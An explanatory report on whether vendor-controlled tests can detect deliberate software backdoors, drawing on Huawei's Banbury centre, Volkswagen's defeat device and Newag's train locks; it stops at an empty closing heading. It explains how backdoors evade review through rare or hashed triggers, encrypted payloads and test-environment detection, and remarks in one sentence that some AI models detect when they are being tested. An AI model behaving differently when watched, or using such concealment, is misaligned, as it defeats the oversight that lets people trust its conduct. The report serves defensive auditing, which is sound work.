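# Whether vendor-controlled testing environments can detect intentional backdoors in software

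## What is an intentional backdoor, and when does a vendor control the test?

An intentional backdoor is a function deliberately hidden in software that gives anyone who knows of it access or control the user has not agreed to. Most buyers cannot inspect how a vendor made its software, so a suspicion that the vendor has hidden a backdoor is hard to confirm or dispel. Schneier (2019), in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, describes the best-known case, in which the Chinese government could require Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, to install backdoors in the 5G routers it sells abroad, and could then use them to eavesdrop or to take control of the routers in wartime. Vendors under suspicion often respond by letting outsiders test the product or read its code on the vendor's terms. Huawei, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the American data-analysis company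 Palantir have all had their software reviewed in this way.

Computing has no agreed technical definition of a backdoor. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposed that a mechanism must meet three conditions to count as one: intent, consent and access. *Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) instead divides a backdoor into four parts, all of which it needs to work. The two central parts are the trigger, which is the input, date, place or other condition that activates the backdoor, and the payload, which is what the backdoor does once it is active. The other two are the source of the trigger, such as a network connection or the system clock, and the privileged state that the attacker reaches at the end.

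*ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a backdoor in sudo, a standard Unix tool that lets a user run a command with someone else's rights after typing a password. The normal code checks the password and stores the result. The altered code then overwrites that result with "success" if the typed password is "let_me_in". That password is the trigger, and the overwriting is the payload. Anyone who knows the password can take full control of any machine that runs the altered version, while sudo works normally for everyone else.

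Real backdoors have often been just as crude. Thomas and Francillon analysed eleven, including one in a D-Link home router. The router opened its settings page without a login to any browser that identified itself with a certain string of characters, which included the word "backdoor" spelled backwards.

### Mistakes, leftovers and disguised flaws

Programmers introduce most security flaws without malicious intent. An accidental vulnerability is a mistake in design or programming that an attacker can exploit, and every large program has some. A forgotten debug account is a less clear case, because a programmer deliberately adds a way around the login to make testing easier and then leaves it in the released product. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) classes such leftovers as intentional but non-malicious. The danger to the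 customer is much the same as from a malicious backdoor, since anyone who learns of the account can use it.

Someone can also plant a flaw that looks like a mistake. Suppose a program reserves room for 80 characters and then copies in a user's name and password without checking their length. A longer input spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker can craft it to make the program run instructions of their choosing. Programmers make this error, called a buffer overflow, by accident, but someone can also write exactly the same code on purpose. Thomas and Francillon call the result a deniable backdoor and conclude that nobody can tell it from an accidental vulnerability on technical grounds alone. New America's *Not Every Huawei Flaw Is a Backdoor* (2019) uses the word "bugdoor" for a related case, a genuine mistake that somebody finds and leaves in place to exploit. Even a complete history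 of who wrote what would look innocent in this case, because the wrongdoing is the decision not to fix the mistake.

Landwehr and colleagues were more hopeful about identifying intent. They granted that a programmer could disguise a malicious flaw as an inadvertent one, but expected investigators to be able to tell the two apart in practice, since hardly anyone accidentally writes a program that secretly abuses its user's rights. That reasoning is fair for a secret password, which Thomas and Francillon also treat as unambiguous, but it doesn't help with a missing length check. Even a secret password shows only that somebody added it deliberately, not why, and manufacturers often explain such discoveries as leftover debugging functions.

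Evidence of intent therefore has to come mostly from outside the code. Investigators can check records of who changed which line and when, or compare successive releases and ask whether a change had any legitimate reason. Thomas and Francillon caution that these methods rest on human judgement and are not proof. In Huawei's case, New America thought it nearly impossible to draw the distinction without good human sources in the communication chain between the company and the Chinese government.

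### Where a backdoor can enter, and how testers look for one

Programmers write and read a program as source code. The build turns the source code into a binary, the machine-readable program that customers run. A tool called a compiler does most of this translation. After the sale, the vendor sends updates that replace some or all of the binary. Someone can insert a backdoor in the source code, the build, the compiler or an update.

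A backdoor in source code is exposed to anyone who reads the code, although Landwehr and colleagues warn that a programmer who knows how the reviewers work may well be able to disguise it. An attacker who has tampered with the build can leave the source code clean and still produce a binary with a backdoor. The computer scientist Ken Thompson described such a compiler in 1984. It inserts a secret way past the Unix password check into the programs it builds, and also installs itself in later versions of the system. Someone can also alter or replace the finished binary, which Landwehr and colleagues consider a good hiding place because binaries are so hard to read. In *The Huawei and Snowden Questions*, Lysne (2018) points out that a vendor can use updates to change software after a customer has installed it, and that customers accept the updates because they need the security repairs that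 come with them. A buyer therefore has to ask whether the vendor will stay trustworthy for the whole life of the product.

Someone other than the vendor's management can plant a backdoor. Lysne cites documents from Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, as showing that the US National Security Agency manipulated Cisco's routers and servers so that they sent internet traffic to the agency. There is no evidence that Cisco knew. In 2016 the security company Kryptowire found that several models of Android phone were sending their owners' text messages, contact lists and call histories to a server in China. A supplier, Shanghai Adups Technology, had written the code, and one of its lawyers said it was in phones sold in the United States by mistake.

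A tester who cannot see inside a program can still do black-box testing, feeding it inputs and observing the outputs. Bokslag (2015), in *Reverse Engineering of RFID devices*, notes that this confines the tester to the product's regular channels, whereas a manufacturer's backdoor often requires a secret value. In a source review, people read the code, usually with the help of search and analysis tools. Landwehr and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cash machine that accepts either the customer's own PIN or 9999. The extra condition would be easy to spot in the code but not by using the machine.

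Binary analysis examines the program that customers run. The tester translates the machine code back into readable instructions and uses a debugger to follow the program step by step as it runs. This can reveal backdoors that black-box testing misses because, as Bokslag observes, a program with a secret trigger must contain code that checks for it. But the work is slow and needs experts. According to Kokkonis and colleagues, backdoor audits require such long manual inspection that often nobody does them.

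### What the vendor may decide

A test is vendor-controlled when the vendor decides at least one thing that matters to the result. The vendor may choose the version testers see, the machine they work on, the tools they use and the time they have. It may also choose which questions its engineers answer, who pays, and what the testers can publish.

Large vendors set many of these conditions openly. According to Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* page, government customers can visit for one day to two weeks. They work on dedicated machines on a private network and may use their own tools if Microsoft approves them. Microsoft's *Government Security Program*, which includes the centres, also offers selected source code online in read-only form and treats what participants receive as confidential. Cisco's customers examine source code in a secure facility at a Cisco site, and Cisco does not hand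 the code over, according to its *Transparency Service Center FAQ* (2020). Cisco's *Technology Verification Service (TVS) At-A-Glance* describes the review as a service that customers pay for. In other arrangements the vendor pays the testers, who may hope for repeat business.

Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative* lets the company refuse any request that could cause a security breach, and excludes intelligence and police agencies with a mandate or capability for offensive hacking. These conditions have ordinary commercial or security reasons, since source code is valuable property and attackers also want to read it.

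The usual arrangements run from nearly complete vendor control to very little:

| Set-up | What the vendor typically decides | What the tester can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor demonstration | Nearly everything, including what appears on the screen | Explanations and prepared examples |
| Vendor reading room | Version, machines, hours and permitted tools | Source code, sometimes also binaries |
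| Vendor-owned centre under government oversight | Staffing, funding and delivery of the code, with officials watching | Source code and equipment, over a long period |
| Independent laboratory using vendor-supplied code | Which code the laboratory receives, and often what it may publish | Source code, with the laboratory's own machines and tools |
| Buyer testing its own purchased copy | Licence terms, updates and built-in barriers to inspection | The binary that customers run, usually without source code |

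One vendor may offer more than one of these arrangements. In Rome and Utrecht, Kaspersky gives visitors only an overview of its engineering and data practices and answers their questions, which is close to a demonstration. At its other centres, visitors can read source code, build the program themselves and compare the result with the public version. Huawei's evaluation centre in the United Kingdom is the best-known vendor-owned centre under government oversight.

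A test with less vendor control is not always more revealing. In a vendor's reading room, testers can see source code that a buyer alone would never see, while a buyer can be certain of examining the product as sold. Tyrol Chamber of Commerce's *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security* (2025) shows the limits of testing products as sold. It covers fourteen business security products, all closed source and with licences that forbid reverse engineering. Only Cisco, Kaspersky and Microsoft advertise centres where outsiders may read the code. Testers installed the products on laboratory machines and recorded all the traffic going in and out. The vendors had no say in how the laboratory ran, but some products used protections that prevented testers from decrypting their traffic, so part of what those products sent stayed unreadable.

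### Honest and hostile vendors

Ordinary testing relies on an honest-vendor assumption, that the vendor wants to know about faults and nobody has arranged the product so that testers will miss them. Testing for backdoors requires a hostile-vendor assumption, that the vendor, or someone with power over it, may be the adversary. The same methods are less useful under the second assumption. Landwehr and colleagues expected extra code review and testing to be reasonably effective against accidental flaws but much less likely to help against malicious ones. Fuzzing, for example, runs a program on very many automatically generated inputs, and fuzzing tools mainly watch for crashes. Kokkonis and colleagues note that a well-made backdoor should not cause a crash.

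Volkswagen's diesel cars are a real example of a product built to pass its tests. Their electronics reduced emissions when they detected a test, but in ordinary use the engines emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the US limit. American authorities had approved the cars. Lysne stresses that the fraud was discovered through the physical behaviour of the engines, not through analysis of the chip.

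Computer security has mostly assumed that the buyer and the maker are allies against a third party, and Lysne shows how many of its methods depend on that assumption. Keeping malicious software out is pointless if the product already contained it on delivery. Comparing a suspect system with a clean copy fails when the clean copy has to come from the suspected maker. Security chips that verify the rest of the machine also have makers, whom the buyer must trust too. Lysne compares the buyer to a householder whose new locks keep out burglars but not the locksmith, who may have kept a key.

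Vendor control matters for the same reason. An honest vendor's choice of version and machine is convenient for the testers, and its engineers save them time. But a hostile vendor can choose a version without the backdoor, and if it knows testing will last two weeks, it can judge how well the backdoor must be hidden to escape detection.

A buyer can adopt the hostile-vendor assumption without accusing anyone. Lysne wrote in 2018 that there was no evidence that Huawei or any other Chinese vendor had misused its position against customers, and noted that an entirely trustworthy company can lose contracts because it has no way to prove it is trustworthy. How seriously a buyer should take the assumption depends partly on the stakes, which are trivial for an alarm clock and very high for a national telephone network, and partly on what the vendor would lose by cheating. A phone maker that stole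 its customers' bank details would probably lose those customers once they found out, so its need to protect its reputation gives them some protection. That protection is weak against eavesdropping that the buyer may never discover. It is even weaker when a hostile state needs the backdoor only once, to shut down another country's network, and does not care whether the vendor ever sells there again.

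## Why can software with a backdoor pass its tests?

A vendor can exploit three weaknesses of testing to hide a backdoor. The trigger can be so rare that no tester will hit it. The software can detect that it is being tested and keep the backdoor inactive until the test ends. And a vendor that controls the testing environment knows in advance what the test will look like. The argument that a vendor-controlled test cannot rule out a backdoor rests on these premises. If it is right, a pass is weak evidence that the software has no backdoor, but it is not evidence that the software has one.

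### Triggers too rare to hit

Suppose a backdoor opens when the program receives one secret k-bit number. There are 2^k such numbers, so a tester who tries N of them at random has a chance of about N/2^k of hitting the right one, as long as N is much smaller than 2^k.

A 64-bit secret takes up eight bytes, no more than a short password, and has about 18.4 billion billion possible values. A tester who ran a billion tests a second for a year would make about 31.5 million billion attempts and have a 0.17% chance of finding the secret. Even without repeating a value, the tester would need about 290 years to reach a 50% chance. Real testing is usually far slower. If a device takes a thousandth of a second to answer, the chance of finding the secret in a year of testing is less than two in a billion.

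Each extra bit in the secret value that triggers a backdoor halves the chance that a random test will set it off. A 32-bit secret would not hide the backdoor from a tester who could try all 4.3 billion values in under five seconds. A trigger can also combine several conditions. Four independent conditions that each hold once in 65,536 cases are together as rare as a match with a 64-bit secret, and a programmer can build them from ordinary things such as the sender of a message or the order of commands.

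The formula assumes that the vendor chose the secret at random and that the tester is guessing blindly. Real backdoors often violate the first assumption. The password in the sudo example, "let_me_in", is nine characters long, but a tester working through a list of common passwords might well find it. The second assumption fails as soon as the tester can read the program. A tester would have been very unlikely to guess the browser name that opened the D-Link router, but a researcher found it by reverse-engineering the router's binary. Tools such as symbolic execution engines automate this work by treating the input as an unknown and solving for the values that lead to each part of the program. If the code compares the input with a stored password, the tool can work out the password.

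### Triggers that nobody can read out of the code

A vendor can hide a backdoor's trigger from testers by storing only a cryptographic hash of it in the program. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length. Computing the hash is easy, but designers of cryptographic hash functions aim to make trying inputs one after another the only practical way to reverse it. The program hashes each input it receives and compares the result with the stored hash. A tester who reads the code can see the comparison and the stored hash, but not which input would match. Symbolic execution gets stuck at the same comparison, because solving for the input would mean reversing the hash.

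Storing a backdoor's trigger as a hash hides the trigger only if it is long and random. If it is short or guessable, a tester can copy the hash and try likely inputs on fast computers, without using the product. The code that compares inputs with the hash also remains visible, so a reviewer can ask what it is for. In login code, the vendor can answer that it checks a password, since careful programmers store ordinary passwords as hashes too.

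A developer can hide the payload in a similar way, by encrypting it with a key that the program computes from the trigger. Until the trigger arrives, the payload is unreadable data. Kaspersky's researchers ran into this problem in 2012 with a spying program called Gauss. Part of it was encrypted and could be decrypted only on a machine with particular folder names and settings. The researchers tried millions of combinations without success, then published the encrypted data and asked for help. Gauss was malware, not a vendor's product, but a vendor could use the same method.

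A block of unexplained encrypted data would look suspicious in source code, but it attracts less attention in a binary. Sasaki and Shimada (2020), in *Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection*, note that manufacturers sometimes legitimately encrypt or obfuscate a device's software to protect their intellectual property.

### Volkswagen's test switch

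A vendor can also reverse the logic, so that the program normally behaves in the unwanted way and stops doing so during a test. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars. Its software was not a backdoor, since it gave nobody access to the cars, but it shows how a product can detect that it is being tested.

American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where the car stood still with its driven wheels on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds for a fixed time. These conditions don't occur together on an ordinary journey. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect whether a test was under way, and fully ran the emission controls only during a test. Security researchers led by Moritz Contag later reverse-engineered the engine software and found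 that it compared the distance driven since the start with stored curves for the official test schedules. The technical documentation described this mechanism as an acoustic function.

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation that wanted to show diesel could be clean, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. The engineers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them in normal traffic, taking one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed tests on rollers at a California state laboratory.

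The university published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars that December to change their software. California's regulators tested the repaired cars and found that the problem had hardly improved. They and the federal agency then refused to approve the next year's diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted it had installed the software that caused the problem. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide, and in the United States it had gone undetected since the 2009 models.

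Repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more passes. The engineers succeeded because they changed the conditions and used their own instruments on cars that Volkswagen had not prepared for them.

A backdoor can pass a test simply by staying idle until the test ends. The one that attackers planted in SolarWinds' network-management software stayed idle for up to two weeks after installation. Some AI models also detect when they are being tested.

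### The trains that stopped at rival workshops

A case in Poland is closer to a true backdoor, though its origin is disputed. In 2017 Newag delivered eleven Impuls trains to Lower Silesian Railways, each of which needed a major overhaul after a million kilometres. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won the overhaul contract by bidding about $750,000 less than Newag, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023). In spring 2022 SPS reassembled the first train following Newag's 20,000 pages of instructions. The on-board computer showed that the train was ready to run, but no power reached the motors. The next train failed in the same way.

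SPS hired three analysts from Dragon Sector, a Polish team known for winning hacking competitions. They had no documentation for the trains' computer and no official way to copy its software, so they found a debugging interface and read out the memory byte by byte. They then compared computers from working and non-working trains and found stored values that differed. After they set these values correctly, the first train started.

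Establishing why the trains had stopped took months. According to BadCyber, the software contained the map coordinates of several repair workshops and disabled a train that spent ten days in one of them. It also contained the coordinates of Newag's own workshop, but with an extra condition, presumably for testing. Some trains locked when a mechanic replaced a certain part, which the computer recognised by its serial number. Another was programmed to fail after a million kilometres. In 24 of the 29 trains they examined, the analysts found functions that did not appear in the operating instructions.

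The software on one train reported a broken compressor if the day was the 21st or later, the month was November or later, and the year was 2021 or later. The operator had booked the train for service in November 2021, but it went in early and came back in January 2022, when the condition no longer held. It failed the following November instead, although nothing was wrong with its compressor. 404 Media's *Polish hackers explain exactly how they fixed trains that the manufacturer bricked* also mentions a compressor failure on 21 December, which fits the same rule.

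The locks also changed over time, as Michał Kowalczyk, one of the analysts, described in iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*. At first the software only counted the days a train stood idle. Two trains then locked up while waiting for a place at SPS, which undermined Newag's explanation that the workshop had damaged them. Newag repaired both, and the analysts later found that their software now waited 21 days instead of ten before locking and also checked the train's location. One batch of trains shut down whenever it passed through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, stranding passengers.

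An ordinary acceptance test would have missed all this, because buyers don't leave a new train in a competitor's workshop for ten days before accepting it. If the analysts are right about the code's purpose, it also meets the definition of a backdoor, because it gave someone control over the trains without their owners' agreement.

Newag denies in *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?", 2025) that it has ever introduced anything meant to make trains fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. It argues that it would have no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage the reputation it relies on to sell trains. It accuses SPS of taking on the work without a licence for the control software, and the analysts of endangering passengers by interfering with that software.

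Newag has been less consistent about where the code came from. Its spokesman said in April 2024 that the source code contained no locking function, and repeated a theory that the hackers had changed the software themselves. Yet Woźniak's *Newag admits* quotes the company's lawsuit as stating that the hackers installed no modified software. European law lets the lawful purchaser of a program decompile it to correct errors, and Newag uses the admission to argue that the hackers corrected none, since they changed only stored settings. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, considered the analysts' conclusions trustworthy.

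The copyright trial opened in Warsaw on 28 August 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to hold it in private. By July 2025 Newag had two suits pending against SPS and the analysts. It was seeking 6.45 million złoty (about $1.7 million) in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and 5.1 million złoty in Gdańsk for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights.

Volkswagen's switch and the train locks both affected ordinary use, which helped investigators. The cars polluted on every journey, and the trains stopped in front of their passengers. A backdoor for eavesdropping can do nothing until its owner activates it, so these cases are weak evidence of how often anyone would find one.

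### Making the test resemble real use

If software can tell a test from real use, the obvious remedy is to make the test match real use. The European Union did this for cars by adding road measurements to its approval tests from 2017. Election officials use a more elaborate version called parallel testing, which California introduced for electronic voting machines in 2004.

Officials normally check voting machines before an election by entering a few known votes and comparing the totals. A program with a backdoor could pass this test by checking the date and miscounting only on election day. In parallel testing, officials choose some machines at random shortly before the polls open and take them out of service. Throughout election day, a team casts votes on them from a script while cameras record every entry. A program that relies on the date will miscount these votes too, and its totals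 will differ from the script.

The method can miss a malicious program that is on only some of the machines. If it is on 5% of them, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none, and officials need to test 59 machines to push that chance below 5%. The test voting also has to look real. Actual voters hesitate, change their minds and choose larger type or another language, while a team reading from a script tends to work at a steady pace. For touchscreen machines that print a completed ballot, the statistician Philip Stark and Ran Xie calculated that officials would have to observe more than a million voters in detail in each jurisdiction to model their behaviour well enough for tests to reliably detect a change in 5% of the votes, but the median American jurisdiction has a turnout of under 3,000.

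A secret trigger defeats parallel testing. An accomplice can switch on the cheating by entering an unusual sequence at a polling station, and the machines in the test room will never receive that sequence. Needing a trigger does make the attack harder, because someone has to visit many polling stations or find a way to send the signal remotely. Even when the test reveals a problem, people have already voted on the other machines.

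Parallel testing is therefore most useful against a backdoor that must operate widely to achieve its purpose, such as one that shifts votes across a state. It offers little protection to a telephone network if the attacker only wants to listen to one person on one day.

### What the vendor knows in advance

Volkswagen's engineers could read about the official test in published regulations. A vendor that hosts the test knows much more, including which machine the testers will use, so its software can check for that machine's serial number or network address. If the vendor has to approve the testers' tools, it can run the same tools beforehand and revise the backdoor until none of them detects it. It can also avoid all of this work by giving the testers a version without the backdoor.

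Sasaki and Shimada, who work for the Japanese electronics company NEC, considered who should inspect devices for backdoors. They concluded that inspection by the manufacturer does not work if the manufacturer is malicious, though an honest one can usefully inspect parts from its suppliers. They thought a government or another trusted third party would be the most reliable inspector, but doubted that one organisation could examine every device. Customers could inspect devices themselves, but small and medium-sized businesses rarely have the engineers to do so.

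If an outside inspector publishes its methods, people who write backdoors can design around them, but if it keeps them secret, customers cannot judge what its certificate is worth. Sasaki and Shimada suggest disclosing only that the inspectors followed a specified procedure, so customers would have to trust the inspectors instead of the vendor. They also accept that every detection method misses some backdoors, and no method could be perfect for all programs, because the general problem is undecidable.

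Advance knowledge of a test helps the vendor most when the test is short and follows a fixed routine. It helps less when experts will spend months reading all the code with their own tools, because the vendor then learns only that it must disguise the backdoor well. Control over publication doesn't help a backdoor pass the test, but it may determine whether customers ever hear of a finding.

### How much a pass should reassure a buyer

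A buyer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor. If 100 of 1,000 products contain a concealed backdoor, the buyer starts with a probability of 10%. A test that catches 5% of the backdoors removes 5 products. The other 95 pass along with the 900 clean products, so the probability that a passing product has a backdoor is 95 out of 995, or about 9.5%. A test that catches 90% lets only 10 through, and the probability falls to 10 out of 910, or about 1.1%.

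If p is the probability before the test that a product has a concealed backdoor, and d is the share of such backdoors that the test catches, the probability after a pass is p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p). This assumes that every clean product passes.

| Probability before the test | After a pass, if the test catches 5% | If it catches 50% | If it catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
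| 10% | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

A weak test will not change how much a buyer trusts the vendor. How much a buyer can learn from a pass depends on the test's detection rate, which vendors rarely mention when they announce a pass.

False alarms weaken the evidence further. For *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (2026), Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues planted backdoors in open-source server programs and asked AI models to find them without the source code. In February 2026 the best model found 49% of the backdoors, and across the models tested, 28% of the checks on clean binaries produced false reports. If a program is thought to have a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, a pass from a tool with both of these rates would lower that chance only to about 7%, and an alarm would raise it only to about 16%.

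The team also expected a skilled analyst to spot those backdoors fairly easily. Measured detection rates generally have this problem, because researchers can count how many planted backdoors a test finds but not the ones that real vendors have hidden successfully. The true rate against a vendor that has rehearsed the test may be far below the published figure.

Repeating a test helps only if each repetition has a new chance of finding a backdoor. If software passes ten independent tests that each have a 5% chance of catching a backdoor, a 10% suspicion that it contains one falls to about 6%. But if the software recognises the testing environment, it will pass ten tests there as easily as one, and the later passes add almost no evidence that it is free of backdoors.

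Engineers use a shortcut called the "rule of three": if a system passes n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound is the failure rate f at which the system would have just a 5% chance of passing all n tests. Solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05 gives f ≈ 3/n when n is large. After a million tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three in a million.

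That reasoning is sound for accidental faults, provided that the tests are random samples of real use. But an attacker who knows a 64-bit trigger succeeds every time, even though the failure rate under random inputs is far below three in a million. And if the software detects when it is being tested, the tests are not samples of real use, however many there are. The rule does work for choosing voting machines in parallel testing, because officials pick them at random and the attacker cannot influence the choice. In that case, 3 divided by 5% gives 60, almost the same as the 59 machines above.

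### What a pass is still good for

Testing is still useful because not every vendor hides a backdoor well. Most backdoors that have come to light were crude, and even a limited review may catch a fixed password. Suppose that half of the 100 backdoors in the example are careless and half are carefully hidden, and that a test catches 90% of the careless ones and 5% of the rest. A pass then lowers the buyer's estimate of the chance of a backdoor from 10% to about 5.5%. But nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from carefully hidden backdoors, whose makers are probably the more capable adversaries.

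Testing also makes cheating harder. The vendor has to design a better trigger, keep it working through each new version, and perhaps prepare a separate version for the testers. More employees will know about the backdoor, and any of them may talk. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who helped develop the diesel software, pleaded guilty in 2016 and agreed to cooperate with American prosecutors.

The threat of ruin can deter a vendor from cheating. On a simple calculation, a vendor gains by cheating if the benefit exceeds the loss from exposure multiplied by the chance of being caught. If that chance is 5%, the loss must be more than 20 times the benefit to deter the vendor, while at 90% it need be only slightly larger than the benefit. The vendor could be caught at any time in the product's life, including through leaks or later research, so the overall chance can be much higher than the detection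 rate of one test.

Newag makes a similar argument in its defence, saying that faults would hurt its sales. But the potential gains were also significant. Kowalczyk told iFixit that the company had charged about €25,000 to unlock a train, and iFixit estimated the market for servicing Impuls trains at around $40 million a year.

Exposure does not always ruin a vendor, either. The diesel affair cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, but the company is still one of the world's largest carmakers, and the prospect of such a loss had not stopped its engineers. In May 2024, five months after the analysts presented their findings, the Polish operator PKP Intercity gave Newag a contract worth 2.7 billion złoty. No court had ruled against Newag, and a customer may have good reasons to buy from it, but a vendor weighing the risks of a backdoor could find the episode somewhat reassuring.

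The terms of a test also affect this deterrent. If the testers can't take anything with them, a vendor whose backdoor isn't found in the agreed two weeks has little more to fear from them. If an independent party keeps a copy of the exact release that customers run, someone with better tools can examine it years later.

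## What have code reviews run on vendors' terms established?

No reviewer has publicly reported an intentional backdoor in the software of Huawei, Palantir or Kaspersky. How much that should reassure a buyer depends on what the reviewers could see. The best-documented case is in Britain, where security-cleared specialists began examining Huawei's equipment in 2010. They eventually reported hundreds of flaws a year, but for most of the first decade they could not show that the code they reviewed was the code running in British networks.

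### Who ran the Huawei centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Its technicians held the highest level of security clearance, but Huawei paid their salaries (Garside, 2016). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in 2020 that the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary and that the NCSC directed it.

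From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the centre. The head of the NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from Huawei's British management, government departments and the telephone companies BT and Vodafone. Under the terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), the board worked by consensus, but GCHQ made the final decision if members disagreed. All members agreed to that report, so the Huawei executives on the board accepted its criticisms of the company, but they also had a say in the wording.

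The two sides divided control of the centre like this:

| Matter | Huawei's part | The British government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Employed them | Vetted them and led the appointment of senior managers |
| Money | Funded the centre | Paid for a yearly audit of its independence |
| Products to examine | No formal say for headquarters | Approved the yearly programme, after consulting the phone companies |
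| Code and equipment | Delivered both | Monitored delivery through the board |
| Findings | Normally received them at the same time as the government and phone companies | Could delay telling Huawei about the most serious flaws |

Huawei delivered the code, which is enough to make this a vendor-controlled test even though the government controlled much of the rest. The appointment of a new managing director in 2015 shows how closely the two sides worked together. According to the *Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016), Huawei drafted the job description and GCHQ agreed it. GCHQ officials and Huawei's global head of cyber security then interviewed the candidates. They chose David Pollington from Microsoft, who travelled to Shenzhen for Huawei to ratify his appointment.

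The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year and found no major concerns. But the board had excluded from the audit whether the arrangement as a whole was appropriate, how capable the staff were, and who could get into the building and its computer systems. The audits are therefore good evidence that Huawei did not interfere through budgets or hiring, but weak evidence that it could not watch the reviewers at work. Government security teams separately judged the premises the centre moved into in 2018 sufficiently secure.

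The auditors also recorded some lapses. In 2019 Huawei received three of the centre's reports, all about low-impact issues, before the NCSC or the phone companies did. It was also late in fulfilling five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests. In 2020 it was late with six of nine hardware requests. The board did not think these delays had harmed the work. It was more concerned about a contractual matter that year. The *Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) states that this matter had "the effect of practically limiting" the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board insisted that the NCSC alone must make this choice, because a hostile vendor that could influence it could steer the reviewers away from a product with a backdoor.

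### What the reviewers found

The centre had 39 employees at the end of 2019. That year they completed 42 evaluations of single products and four of whole networks, along with several special reports. Even if all the employees had worked only on the 46 evaluations, each evaluation would have received an average of only about ten months of one person's time. The Oversight Board considered the products too large and complex for the analysts to examine effectively without tools to scan the code automatically.

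Huawei added to the centre's workload by maintaining different versions of the same product for different customers and issuing patches that changed much of the code. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said that all five came from one global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on anything that reviewers in other countries had learned.

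Even so, the team reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the phone companies in 2018, according to the board's *Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), and the number rose significantly in 2019. Many were serious, basic flaws, such as default passwords, weak cryptography, and buffer overflows in parts of the software that anyone on the public network could reach. The NCSC attributed the increase to the reviewers' growing skill and to some particularly badly written components, and did not think that Huawei's code had become worse.

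Reviewers who closely studied the software for Huawei's 4G base station found the code disorderly. A well-run product needs one up-to-date copy of OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library for encrypted connections. This software had 70 complete copies in four versions and 304 partial copies in 14 versions. Huawei's next major release had only six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

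The reviewers also counted calls to unsafe functions for copying data in memory. These functions make buffer overflows more likely, and Huawei's own rules had banned them. The binary on one circuit board that handled traffic from outside contained more than 5,000 calls to safe memory-copying functions and more than 600 to unsafe ones. Of the calls to functions that copy text, 22% were to unsafe ones.

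Some of Huawei's source code concealed its use of unsafe copying functions. A safe copying function takes the size of the destination as an input and does not write beyond it. In several places Huawei's programmers had added a line instructing the compiler to replace the safe function with the ordinary one and discard the size. The binary therefore contained unsafe calls where the rest of the source code showed safe ones. The Oversight Board commented that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

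Someone planting a deniable backdoor could use the same trick. More likely, programmers who had been told to stop using unsafe functions wanted their code to pass an internal check. The reviewers had found deliberate concealment in the source code, but they could explain it only by judging the programmers' motives. They also needed the binary to measure the effects of the concealment.

A repair in 2019 raised a similar question. The centre had found critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed broadband lines, serious enough that British phone companies had to take what the Oversight Board called "extraordinary action". Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that switched off the product's secondary security checks. A hidden command that disables security closely resembles a backdoor. The NCSC attributed it to Huawei's poor repair process, and the board described it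 as a complete lack of security awareness.

In its 2019 and 2020 reports, the board recorded the NCSC's belief that Chinese state interference had not caused the defects. This judgement is meaningful because it comes from an intelligence agency with years of access to the code, but it covers only the flaws that the centre had found.

The number of flaws found shows that the reviewers were competent and independent enough to embarrass the company that paid them. But if a small team keeps finding hundreds of vulnerabilities a year, many more probably remain, and an attacker who knows of one may not need a backdoor. The board warned that someone who knew of the flaws and had enough access might be able to read users' traffic or stop part of a network from working. Some of the serious vulnerabilities the centre had reported were still present in newer versions. Neglect is enough to explain this,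 but a backdoor disguised as a bug would look the same.

### The code under review and the code in the networks

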